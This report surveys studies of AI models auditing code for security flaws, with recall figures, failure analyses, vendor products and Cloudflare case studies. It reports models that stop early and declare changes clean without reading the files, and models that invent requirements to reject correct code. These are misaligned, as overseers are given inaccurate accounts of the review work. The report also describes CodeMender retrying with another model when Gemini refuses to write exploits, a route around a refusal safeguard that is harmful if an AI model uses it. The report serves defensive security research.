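Airbnb gives its agent different instructions for the two jobs. When reviewing a pull request, the agent reports only security problems that the change introduces. It considers older code only if the change calls, extends, enables or rewires something demonstrably insecure, as the clinic's new line does with `emailInvoice`. Airbnb also gives the agent a list of problems to ignore and tells it to miss a theoretical issue rather than raise a doubtful one. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri explain that developers stop trusting a tool that reports problems they did not cause.

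When searching a repository, the agent must map the program, follow the data and check every entry point. Its instructions include worked examples of vulnerabilities common at Airbnb.

The choice between auditing all the code and reviewing each pull request depends partly on how the software was built. When an author model builds a new program from scratch, the first audit has to cover everything because no earlier version exists for comparison. Later changes can go through pull request review, which takes less work but can miss a vulnerability created by several changes that each look safe alone.

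### Airbnb's test on its own vulnerabilities

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested both kinds of audit in a study published in November 2026, using vulnerabilities that Airbnb had already fixed. The reports came from outside researchers who report flaws for a reward, security firms that Airbnb had hired to attack its systems, and Airbnb's own engineers. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri kept only the vulnerabilities that Airbnb had fixed through a pull request to the application's code. Many of these involved missing or faulty permission checks, so they adjusted the mix, partly by their own judgement.

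For the repository test, the researchers took a copy of the code from just before each repair. A vulnerability that was real and visible in the code should be present in that copy and absent from one taken just after the repair. An AI judge with access to the original report checked both copies, and the researchers kept only the cases where it found the vulnerability before the repair and not after. This left 49 repository states. The check removes cases where the supposed repair did something else. It may also make the test a little easier, since it drops vulnerabilities that an AI model can't recognise even with a description.

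The pull request test was harder to prepare because Airbnb's records identified the change that fixed each vulnerability but not the one that introduced it. An AI tool examined the code that the fix had removed or reversed and suggested which pull requests had probably introduced the vulnerability. One of the researchers checked the suggestions by hand and confirmed 40 pull requests. The researchers excluded vulnerabilities that took several pull requests to create, such as when one adds unsafe code behind a disabled feature and another enables the feature.

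The auditor saw neither the report nor any hint that a vulnerability existed. GPT-5.5 then judged whether acting on the auditor's findings would have substantially removed the known vulnerability. Recall is the share of cases in which it would have. The researchers tested three models with Airbnb's normal instructions, then had GPT-5.5 study the misses and revise the instructions once. The table gives recall, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

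| Model | 40 pull requests, normal instructions | 40 pull requests, revised instructions | 49 repository states, normal instructions | 49 repository states, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6) | 67.3% (53.4–78.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0) | 30.0% (18.1–45.4) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2) | 69.4% (55.5–80.5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7) | 44.9% (31.9–58.7) |

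Even the best auditor missed more than 40% of the pull requests that had introduced a vulnerability. The ranking of the models is less certain. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests was the only reliable difference after correcting for the number of comparisons. Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 on repositories and every gain from the revised instructions could easily be due to chance. The largest of those gains amounted to four cases.

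GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on pull requests is also doubtful. The judge could not reach a verdict on seven of Sonnet 4.6's 40 reviews, compared with one each for the other models. If all seven had counted as successes, Sonnet 4.6 would have scored 50%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure whether it favoured its own reviews.

All three models scored higher on repositories, and Sonnet 4.6's recall more than doubled. But the repository instructions called for a more thorough search and included examples, and the agent started from a list of modified files. If those were the files that the later repair changed, as seems likely, the agent knew roughly where to look. The higher scores therefore don't show that vulnerabilities are easier to find in a whole program than in a small change, and a team that searches a large program without such a list should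 expect lower recall.

#### Why the auditors missed vulnerabilities

The researchers also read the record of each run, which shows every file the agent opened and what it wrote. Opus 4.7 mostly failed by stopping early. In 21 of the 31 missed pull requests they examined, it used its tools fewer than five times. In 12 of all 40 pull requests, it reported no problems without opening any files. These were typically small changes, such as a one-line parameter edit, a new feature switch or a configuration file change. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri note that permission flaws often enter a program through changes like these.

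Early stopping almost disappeared in the repository test. Opus 4.7 used tools an average of 16.1 times per case, compared with 5.8 on pull requests, and its recall also rose. A team could probably avoid some of these misses by requiring the auditor to read the surrounding code before approving even a one-line change, though the study did not test this.

Sonnet 4.6 explored much more, averaging 25.3 tool uses per pull request, but often drew the wrong conclusion from what it read. In some cases it identified risky code, found a permission check on a similar function nearby, and stopped without confirming that the check covered the risky code.

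In other cases, Sonnet 4.6 flagged something odd but did not identify the attack it made possible. For example, both models examined a service that failed to check who was calling it. Sonnet 4.6 described the code as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use the service, without signing in, to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. A developer who read only Sonnet 4.6's description would have little reason to delay the release.

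GPT-5.5 had a different weakness involving SnakeYAML, a library that reads YAML, a text format for storing settings and data. By default, SnakeYAML lets the text specify what kinds of object the program creates, so an attacker who controls the text can run their own code on the server. In three repository cases, GPT-5.5 opened the file containing an unsafe SnakeYAML call but reported nothing, so more exploration would not have helped. Sonnet 4.6 found the pattern reliably. A rule-based scanner run alongside the auditor could catch such a call.

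The instructions to avoid doubtful findings probably contributed to the misses too, because they give an auditor reason to leave out suspicions it can't fully confirm. When the models missed a vulnerability in a pull request, they usually reported nothing (74% of the time for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 90% for Opus 4.7).

#### What the recall figures leave out

The study did not measure precision, so a team can't tell from it how many findings it would have to read for each one worth fixing. The researchers knew of one vulnerability in each case and could not tell whether an additional finding was a false alarm or a real problem that nobody had reported. In one repository case, Sonnet 4.6 missed the known vulnerability, which exposed private messages through one entry point, but reported eight other findings about missing permission checks in the same service. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri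 regard such findings as good behaviour in a repository search and describe many of them as real, but nobody confirmed them.

The results also come from one run per model at one company, and the study did not separate AI-written code from code written by people. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may avoid some of these mistakes.

### Comparing code with its specification

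Airbnb's auditor looks for attacks, but an auditor can also compare the code with its specification, the description of what the code should do. This could reveal that the author model left out a rule from the design document. The auditor must be able to recognise correct code as well as faulty code, because one that rejects nearly everything would be useless even if it caught every mistake.

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) reported that models often reject correct programs. Their 2026 paper, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, extended this work by testing five models on more than 700 pairs of short Python programs. Each pair had a written requirement and contained one correct program and one faulty one. The models had to decide whether each program met its requirement, without running it. They gave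 a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict plus, for any rejection, an explanation and a corrected program.

Asking for an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict made most of the models stricter. On one set of programs, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict and 73.2% when it had to do all three. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash from 25.6% to 34.1%. GPT-4o also stopped accepting faulty programs almost entirely, but a developer would have had to deal with far more unjustified rejections.

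Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the model claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the failure. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement, and in 11.7% it misread a real one. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a reviewer to cite the requirement that the code breaks and give an input on which it fails, which would make unsupported claims easier to spot.

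#### A repeat with newer models

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The newer models were also stricter when they had to explain and repair, but they rejected far fewer correct programs overall.

| Share of correct programs rejected | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and repair |
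|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original scoring | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after correcting the labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Many of the apparent mistakes were correct rejections of defective programs. Farrag found that the original study's software never ran the tests for the largest of its three sets of programs, so every program that loaded had passed. Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests and added Java versions of some tasks. A closer check still found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs. In many of these cases, a model had named the defect when it rejected the program.

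The corrected rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected, so some faulty programs they accepted probably still count as correct. But the correction leaves little doubt that the original study made the models look worse than they were.

In the longer reviews, when a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its repair passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two sets with the strongest tests. AI judges found that the explanation identified the defect in 99.5% of these reviews. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are faulty, asking for explanations and repairs would add about two unjustified rejections and produce about nine working repairs. But roughly a third of all rejections would be of correct programs.

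Letting a reviewer run code did not necessarily improve its judgement. In a smaller test, Farrag gave 300 programs to an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to run Python. It rejected all 157 faulty programs and 26 of the 143 that the test counted as correct. The agent tried to run code in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it ran only its own repaired version of the program. A successful run of the repaired version doesn't show that the original was broken, so a team that wants evidence of a defect should make the auditor run the original code.

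These experiments used short, self-contained functions, so the rates may not hold for a pull request that touches several files. They also tested whether programs gave the right answers, and code can match its specification and still be vulnerable. For example, code that followed the clinic's original plan would pass this kind of review despite the missing ownership check.

### Testing what the developer assumed

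To find such a vulnerability, an auditor has to notice what the plan assumes. Liu and Böhme (2026) built a method called CREED around this idea in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. CREED uses a single set of instructions to take a model through four questions about a function: what the code does, what the developer must have believed when writing it, whether that belief is reasonable, and under what conditions it would be false.

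Liu and Böhme illustrate the method with two real vulnerabilities.

| Step | Signing in to a website | Cancelling a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The code returns the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password | The code checks that the payment belongs to the current site and is still pending |
| Belief | An attacker can't tell the two cases apart | Belonging to the site is enough to authorise the cancellation |
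| Is it reasonable? | Yes, this is standard practice | No, a user of the site may not own the payment |
| When is it false? | When one case takes noticeably longer than the other | When a user cancels someone else's payment |

The sign-in code scrambles the submitted password before comparing it with the stored one, which takes time. It skips this step if the user doesn't exist, so it responds faster. An attacker can therefore try a list of email addresses and learn from the response times which ones have accounts. The developer had kept this information out of the error message but not out of the response times. None of the four other methods that Liu and Böhme tested found this flaw.

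The clinic's `emailInvoice` function also relies on the assumption that only the billing job will call it. That was reasonable until the new line let patients call the function too.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects. The vulnerabilities all became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have seen them. CREED correctly explained 39 of them. The same model found 34 when it had extra time to reason and more general instructions to look for vulnerabilities. A lead of five is small in a sample of 50, but removing parts of the method also lowered the score. CREED found only 30 without the step that identifies the code's actions, and 33 without either of the checks on beliefs.

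CREED was also fairly good at distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code. In 33 of the 50 cases, it reported the known vulnerability in the original function but not in the repaired version.

The method produces many findings to review. CREED reported 310 on the 50 functions, or 7.9 for each known vulnerability it found. When the researchers checked the first finding for each function, 37 of the 50 were genuine, including 14 vulnerabilities they had not been looking for. Adding other agents to debate the findings cut the ratio to 2.8 per known vulnerability found, but the number of known vulnerabilities found fell from 39 to 18.

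Every function in the test had a known vulnerability, but most functions in a real program do not. If CREED reported six findings per function in a program with 1,000 functions, someone would have to sort through 6,000 findings. A team would need to choose which functions to examine, such as those that a pull request changes or that handle external data.

CREED also examines one function at a time. Of the 13 initial findings that proved false, ten described a danger that code elsewhere in the program already prevented. Some of the information an auditor needs isn't in the code at all. CREED missed a vulnerability in a file-sharing program because it had not been given the program's rule that people who can't download a file must not share it either. Liu and Böhme suggest giving the auditor the application's security policy, which a design document can supply if it states such rules.

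### The laboratories' own auditing products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer products that audit code with their own models. According to their documentation, the products find vulnerabilities, check them and propose repairs for a person to approve. The products differ in how much code they examine and whether they run it to check a finding.

| Product | What it reads | How it checks a finding |
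|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex Security | A copy of the repository and its past changes, or individual changes | Tries to reproduce the vulnerability in an isolated environment |
| Anthropic's Claude Security, hosted service | Connected repositories, including their history | Puts the finding through "adversarial verification" |
| Anthropic's Claude Security, plugin | The developer's local copy, or a set of saved changes | Has separate agents analyse the finding |
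| Google's CodeMender | Files on the customer's machine, sending selected contents to Google | Builds the program and tries to exploit the vulnerability |

OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a service that connects to repositories on GitHub, a website where developers store code. The service builds a threat model of the program, which users can correct, and scans either the whole repository or individual changes. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, it copies the repository into a temporary container isolated from other systems and can report findings without building the program. It then tries to reproduce each likely vulnerability in the container and keeps the output as evidence. If the attempt fails, the finding stays marked as unvalidated. A first scan can take several hours, or several days for a large repository. Later scans are usually faster because they concentrate on new changes.

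OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* lists other forms of the audits: a plugin that scans code on the developer's own computer, a reviewer for pull requests, and a command-line tool that can run with a project's other automatic checks. OpenAI also provides a more thorough "deep scan" of a whole repository, which repeats the search before checking the results and takes more time and computing power.

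Anthropic's hosted service makes one deep scan and then keeps scanning as the code changes. According to *Claude Security*, the service uses Claude Mythos, the company's strongest model for security work, and can follow data across several repositories. This could help with a program like the clinic's if the website and billing system are in separate repositories, because an auditor given only the billing system would miss that patients can reach it.

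Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes a plugin that can scan a whole repository, a pull request or a single saved change. The plugin uses the models available in the developer's account. One group of agents maps the program, builds a threat model and looks for vulnerabilities, and another group reviews the findings before they reach the report. Anthropic describes this review as analysis and mentions running a project's tests only to check proposed repairs, so a developer who wants to see an attack succeed may have to try it separately.

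Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, so one clean report is weak evidence that a program is safe. The plugin also runs with the developer's permissions and adds no isolation. Anthropic advises developers to isolate the whole session before scanning code they don't trust.

Google released CodeMender in preview in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, explain that CodeMender writes an attack and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer controls. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, a program on the customer's machine sends Google's servers selected files or excerpts and the results of commands, but never the full repository. CodeMender can also import and check findings from other scanners.

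Writing an attack can trigger a model's safety restrictions. Google Cloud says that the standard versions of Gemini 4 may refuse to generate exploits or verify vulnerabilities, and that CodeMender then retries with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, or with the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash if the customer lacks access to Flash Cyber. The model that checks a finding may be weaker than the one the customer chose. Google Cloud doesn't publish formal evaluations of CodeMender for each programming language, so customers would have to test it on their own past vulnerabilities, as Airbnb did with its agent.

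## Which defects the audits find and which they miss

Recall figures like those from Airbnb's test average over defects that differ greatly in how hard they are to find. An auditor can recognise an unsafe database query from a single line of code, but it has to know who owns an invoice and which checks run before a download to see that a patient can download someone else's invoice. The table sorts vulnerabilities by what an auditor must know to find them, with examples from the dental clinic.

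| What the reviewer must know | Example | Design audit | Code audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local pattern | The search page pastes a patient's words into a database query | Can't see the line, but can require safe queries | Visible in a few lines |
| A path across files | A new button reaches `emailInvoice` without an ownership check | Can see that the plan lacks the check, but not that the code does | Visible if the auditor follows the whole request |
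| Behaviour over time | Two staff members refund the same bill at the same moment, and both refunds go through | Can see a missing expiry time or a missing rule on simultaneous requests | Visible in principle, but the code works when requests arrive one at a time |
| The deployment | The server runs with the sample password from its instructions | Can require a unique password | Visible only if the settings are in the repository |
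| The purpose of the system | Staff can cancel a bill that an insurer has already paid | Visible if the document states the rule | Visible if the auditor can infer the rule or receives it |

### Unsafe patterns in a few lines

AI auditors are good at finding injection flaws, in which text from a user changes a command that the program runs. Conventional static analysers can find them too. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing tool of the same name, which runs on the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5. The tests used the injection tasks in the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial programs with labelled vulnerabilities. The tool did better than every other tool in the comparison on the Python tasks, but on the Java tasks it came behind CodeQL, a conventional analyser, and IRIS, which combines CodeQL with a language model.

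An AI auditor can miss a pattern that a scanner would catch every time, as GPT-5.5 did with the unsafe YAML calls at Airbnb. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI agents with the commercial scanner Snyk Code and concluded that the two catch different problems. Its recall figures can't show which is better, because the benchmark used Snyk Code's findings as the answer key. Snyk Code therefore scores 100% by definition, and a real vulnerability that only an agent found counts as unmatched.

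### Missing and faulty permission checks

Duarte and colleagues also give an example almost identical to the clinic's original invoice flaw and point out that the same code would be correct in a program where everyone shares the invoices.

One test of whether an AI auditor can identify such flaws used 30 real examples, publicly reported in 2025 or later, from 25 open-source web applications. The conventional analysers CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, although Semgrep reported 6,398 other findings. An agent running MiniMax-2.5 and told to audit the whole repository found three. ABSENTIA, using the same model, found 19.

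The difference comes from how ABSENTIA organises the search. It first lists the program's routes, which are the combinations of web address and action that the program accepts, and assigns an agent to each route. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, such as that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it, and finds the code that enforces this. It then tries to describe a request that would violate the guarantee but that the code would still accept.

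The undirected agent had no such list, and the programs had a median of 220 routes. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns. In 24 of the 30 runs it declared the audit finished, and in the other six it ran out of context. A team that gives an auditor a whole repository and a general instruction to find vulnerabilities may get a short list of findings because the auditor read little of the code.

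ABSENTIA's own misses mostly had a different cause. In eight of the 11 cases it missed, an agent received the vulnerable route but did not see the flaw, and in the other three ABSENTIA failed to list the route. Two of the 19 successes are doubtful because ABSENTIA still reported the flaws after the developers had fixed them. When the researchers audited eight of the smaller programs five times each, six gave the same result every time, which suggests that repeating the audit would recover few of the misses.

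Some permission flaws come from a check that tests the wrong thing. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes one in Outline, a program for sharing documents. A user with permission to edit a document could give a whole group administrator rights over it, because the server checked whether the user could edit, not whether they could manage users. GitHub's AI auditor, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, found the flaw on its first run and correctly described how to exploit it.

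Cao and Chaddha's *Everyone is finding vulns. The hard part is proving them* describes another flaw, which their company's AI auditor, Neo, found in Budibase, a tool for building internal business applications. Budibase let other services call certain addresses without signing in. But it searched for those addresses in the entire request, including the optional part at the end that a visitor can fill with anything, so adding the right text there opened every other address too. The rule looks correct to a reader who doesn't know that an outside library passes on the entire request. Neo tested the flaw on a running copy of Budibase and got in.

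### Races, delays and expiry times

Some code handles one request correctly but fails when two arrive together. Suppose a clinic's server checks that a bill hasn't been refunded, sends the money and then marks the bill as refunded. If two staff members press the refund button at the same moment, both checks can pass before either request marks the bill, and the server sends the money twice. A test that sends only one request will never trigger this race condition.

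An auditor can find such flaws by reading the order of the steps. GitHub's auditor found a related mistake in the chat program Rocket.Chat. In one configuration, the server started comparing the submitted password with the stored one but did not wait for the result. The programming language treated the unfinished comparison as a match, so anyone could sign in to an account with any password. The auditor had to follow the result through several files to find this.

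Little is known about how many flaws of this kind auditors miss. The evidence consists mostly of examples they found, which can't show what share of all such flaws they catch.

Expiry times are a different problem because the code may match a document that is wrong, as with the five-minute limit in Farrag's experiment.

### Settings and secrets

A safe program can become vulnerable through the way someone installs it. Neo found an example in ClaudecodeUI, a web interface for Anthropic's coding agent. The server uses a secret key to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. If the person installing the program doesn't set a key, the server uses a default that anyone can read in the public code. An attacker can then forge a token and, through another flaw, run commands on the server.

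The default key is visible in one file, but the auditor also had to work out whether users were likely to change it. Neo compared the code with the sample settings file and found that the sample didn't mention the key. Someone who followed the instructions wouldn't learn that it needed changing.

This worked because both files were in the repository. An auditor that reads only the repository can't tell whether the clinic's database accepts connections from the whole internet, or whether a staff member has given the server more access than it needs. It can report which settings the code relies on and leave someone to check the live ones. The design audit can reduce the risk by requiring that the server not start without a unique key.

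### Business rules

A business-logic vulnerability lets a user break a rule specific to one application, often through a request that looks normal. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Graylog, a program for managing computer logs. Users were supposed to create access tokens, which let software act on their behalf, only for their own accounts. The server checked whether a user had permission to create a token but not whether the token was for their own account, so an ordinary user could create one for an administrator. Nothing crashed, and the server's reply was the same as for a legitimate request.

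Yang and colleagues built a test, AnonVul, from 132 such vulnerabilities in open-source software. Six AI agents each had two attempts at every vulnerability, one with only the running program and one with its source code as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The agents had to carry out the attack, and hidden software checked whether it had worked.

| Agent's model | Running program only | With source code |
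|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.5% | 7.6% |

Access to the code helped every model, but even the best missed almost three quarters of the 132 vulnerabilities. All the agents together found 63.

More time and money helped only a little. The researchers took ten vulnerabilities that every agent had missed, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, five of them within the original limits. OpenAI's safeguards blocked every attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so the test doesn't measure how well that model can find such flaws.

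Yang and colleagues also hid the names of the programs, since an agent that recognises a program may remember its published vulnerabilities. In a test on 20 of the programs, restoring the names raised the success rate from 21% to 41%. A new AI-built program has no published vulnerabilities to remember, so 21% is the better guide to how an auditor would do on one.

The most common reason for failure, in 35% of the unsuccessful attempts, was that the agent did not identify which users should be barred from which actions. In Gitea, a program for hosting code, people with read-only access could obtain a software release before it was published. GPT-5.4 reported four real defects in Gitea but did not identify that the release was meant to be private.

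Other failures came at the attack stage. Kimi K2.6 read the code of n8n, a tool for automating tasks, and noticed that it let users stop a task without checking who owned it, but never tested this with two different users. An audit that only had to report suspicious code might have caught this defect, so AnonVul probably understates what an auditor could report. Its scores also don't count real defects other than the target, such as the four in Gitea.

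### The claim that AI auditors miss business logic

GitHub used an AI auditor on 40 projects, most of them websites with many users. The auditor first suggested possible problems, then checked them against the code in a fresh session. It accepted 25% of the suspected business-logic flaws, 16% of the suspected access-control flaws and none of the suspected SQL injections. GitHub's conclusion was nearly the opposite of the common view that AI auditors catch patterns and miss business logic.

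Those percentages show how often the model agreed with its own earlier suggestions, not what share of the real vulnerabilities it found, and the 25% represents only six of 24 suspicions. GitHub's staff examined the 91 distinct problems the model had accepted and considered 19 serious enough to report. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the auditor missed in those projects. The absence of SQL injections may simply mean the programs had few.

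AI audits can find permission flaws. ABSENTIA found most of those in its test, and GitHub's auditor found others that had gone unnoticed in online shops for years. In WooCommerce, for example, any signed-in customer could view the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who had ordered without an account.

In each of these successes, the auditor could easily infer the rule. Code that stores an account number with each invoice strongly suggests who may read it, and almost everyone would agree that shoppers shouldn't see each other's addresses. But an auditor can't infer the clinic's rule about bills that an insurer has already paid if the author model never wrote any code for it. The auditor can find that flaw only if someone has recorded the rule, for instance in the design document.

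AnonVul's much lower scores are consistent with this. Many of its vulnerabilities are also permission flaws, but its agents had to explore a whole program within a short time limit and then exploit what they found. ABSENTIA's agents each received one route and only had to describe the attack.

### Flaws typical of AI-written code

How much these gaps matter depends on which flaws author models tend to produce. Several 2026 studies count these flaws by type, but the counting method strongly affects the results.

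*The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, from Theori's AI auditing product Xint, has the most detailed breakdown. Leano (2026) describes the study in *What Type of Security Flaws Does AI Code Produce?* The study covered 27 small programs that Claude and OpenAI models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, built from either casual requests or careful instructions. It also covered Gnuboard7, a large existing system for running websites and discussion boards, which AI had reworked to make it more secure.

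| Type of flaw | 27 small new programs | Gnuboard7 |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on use, so an attacker can overload the server | 71 | 22 |
| Missing or faulty permission checks | 22 | 66 |
| Access to files or systems that should be out of reach | 10 | 44 |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 | 18 |
| Weak credentials and exposed secrets | 18 | 0 |
| Race conditions | 10 | 20 |
| Injection | 3 | 41 |
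| Other | 37 | 27 |

The flaws in the small programs were mostly missing limits. A page might let a visitor request every record at once, or try passwords as fast as the server can answer. Exposed secrets were less common but more serious, accounting for 11 of the 23 flaws that Xint rated critical in these programs. Both kinds of flaw are easy to overlook because the program works normally despite them.

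Permission flaws made up 11% of the flaws in the small programs and 28% of those in Gnuboard7. Xint concludes that the models that write the code handle simple permissions well but make more permission errors as a program grows. That is plausible, since a large application needs the right check in hundreds of places, but one large program isn't enough evidence to establish it. Gnuboard7 also differs from the small programs in purpose, programming language and history.

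Xint counted only flaws that its own auditor found, so types that the auditor tends to miss will look rare. The report is also inconsistent about how the company confirmed the flaws. It calls all 434 findings proven exploitable in one place, but elsewhere it says that they are not proven by exploits and that the checks relied on reading the code.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) is a clearer case of a study whose method determined its result. Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write three office scripts each, one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails and one to sort files. They then told Claude Code to review the nine scripts and list no more than five problems in each. It listed 45, the maximum allowed.

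Claude Code also merged the 45 findings into 17 types, and the researchers reported that the three models that wrote the scripts had similar numbers of flaws. But with five findings for every script, the totals could hardly have differed much. Some of the types, such as unused code, are not vulnerabilities by themselves. The study shows what kinds of flaws Claude Code notices in short scripts, including file paths that a user can redirect and email fields that an attacker can alter, but it can't show how common they are.

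In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven older models with 81 requests that earlier researchers had written to provoke 12 types of weakness. Each type had three to nine requests, so the number of weaknesses found of each type partly reflects how many requests targeted it. The study used CodeQL to check for six of the types and GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test, to check for the others.

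Morkonda and colleagues report that most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. But they assigned severity by type, without examining each vulnerability. Of the 12 types, 11 had been rated high or critical in advance, so almost any set of findings would have led to the same conclusion.

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) studied which flaws go away when models receive better instructions or extra training. The study used five models, including GPT-5, and counted flaws with CodeQL alone. SQL injection disappeared, but missing limits on use and poor checks on user input were harder to remove, and some repairs introduced new input-checking flaws. Xint used a different method on its small programs and found the same difference between injection and missing limits, which makes the difference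 more believable.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications that people had built largely by describing what they wanted to an AI agent. In the applications already in public use, the vulnerabilities were concentrated in access control, injection and authentication. Injection is therefore still worth checking for, even if the newest models rarely introduce it into small programs.

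The survey *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) supports Kabanov's explanation that models often fail to apply defences they know. It compared models' answers to 6,382 questions about secure programming with the code they wrote. Models that knew more wrote safer code, but all of them applied the rules less well than they understood them.

Some of the code followed the relevant rule and was still vulnerable, for example because a check was in the wrong place. An auditor that only looks for the presence of a check will pass such code. Patir and colleagues warn that a static analyser can also miss a flaw that an actual attack would reveal. Studies that rely only on the static analyser CodeQL, such as Jahromi's, may therefore undercount permission flaws in particular.

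### Cloudflare's vinext

In February 2026, an engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. Faulkner reports in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that AI wrote almost every line of the new version, called vinext, for about $1,100. AI agents reviewed the pull requests, and other agents dealt with the reviewers' comments. Vinext had more than 1,700 automated tests, some of them from Next.js. Cloudflare released it with a warning that it was experimental, though some customers were already using it on live websites.

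Several outside teams then audited it. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) describes an overnight scan by the company's AI auditor, which a researcher had told where to look. The scan produced 45 findings, and the researcher confirmed 24 by hand. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a 24-hour scan by agents from cubic, which sells AI code review.

| Flaw in vinext | What could happen | What a reviewer had to know | Found by |
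|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests shared one store of session data | One user received another user's session | Behaviour over time | Hacktron |
| Two parts of the program decoded web addresses at different stages | A visitor opened an administrator's page without signing in | A path across files | Hacktron |
| Saved responses did not record who had asked for them | One user's private data went to everybody | An undocumented rule in Next.js | Hacktron |
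| The finished program ignored sign-in checks written in a newer Next.js style | Private pages became public, although they were protected during development | The deployment | cubic |

The tests missed the mixed-up sessions because they sent one request at a time. They missed the ignored sign-in checks because Cloudflare had copied tests for each main feature but left out a test for this kind of failure. The defect in saved responses involved a precaution that Next.js uses to keep private data separate. The Next.js documentation doesn't mention this precaution, so nothing prompted an author model working from the documentation to include it.

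Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also audited vinext within days of its release, according to PentesterLab (2026). Vercel's chief executive (@rauchg) announced seven vulnerabilities, two critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron and cubic sell auditing tools, so all three had something to gain from finding flaws. But Hacktron published working attacks for its main findings, and Vercel had independently reported some of the same flaws.

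An earlier AI review had therefore let serious vulnerabilities through. Faulkner doesn't say whether Cloudflare's reviewing agents were told to look for attacks, so the case shows the limits of routine AI review more than those of an adversarial audit. The later audits took place after release, but they mainly examined code that Cloudflare could have audited the same way beforehand.

### Cloudflare's workers-oauth-provider

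An earlier Cloudflare project shows how a flaw can enter the code even when the plan is sound. The company wrote most of its workers-oauth-provider library with Claude and stated that security experts had thoroughly reviewed every line. The library handles OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account on another. After the person agrees, the server sends a temporary code to the application's web address. The server must first check that the address is on the application's approved list, or an attacker can substitute their own address and receive the code.

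The library did not make this check. It checked the address only later, when the application exchanged the code for lasting access, according to OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. An attacker could impersonate a user who had previously approved the application if the server approved repeat requests automatically and the user visited a malicious website. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in version 0.0.5. The entry doesn't name who found the flaw or mention an AI review, so the known failure is one of human review.

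The library's author had thought about the requirement a lot during the design but forgot to make sure the check was in the code. An audit of the design would probably have found nothing wrong. A code auditor could have caught the omission by comparing the code with the public OAuth standard, which mentions the check, or with the design document, if that mentioned it too.

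## Telling real defects from false alarms

Hacktron's researcher confirmed only about half of the vinext findings by hand. In most audits, someone has to do this kind of checking, because a false alarm tends to come with an explanation and proposed fix as detailed as those for a real defect.

### Why auditors report faults that do not exist

Telling an AI auditor to find faults can make it more likely to report a defect when it is unsure. Jin and Chen's experiments, and Farrag's repeat of them, showed a mild form of this effect. Models rejected correct programs more often when they also had to explain and repair any faults.

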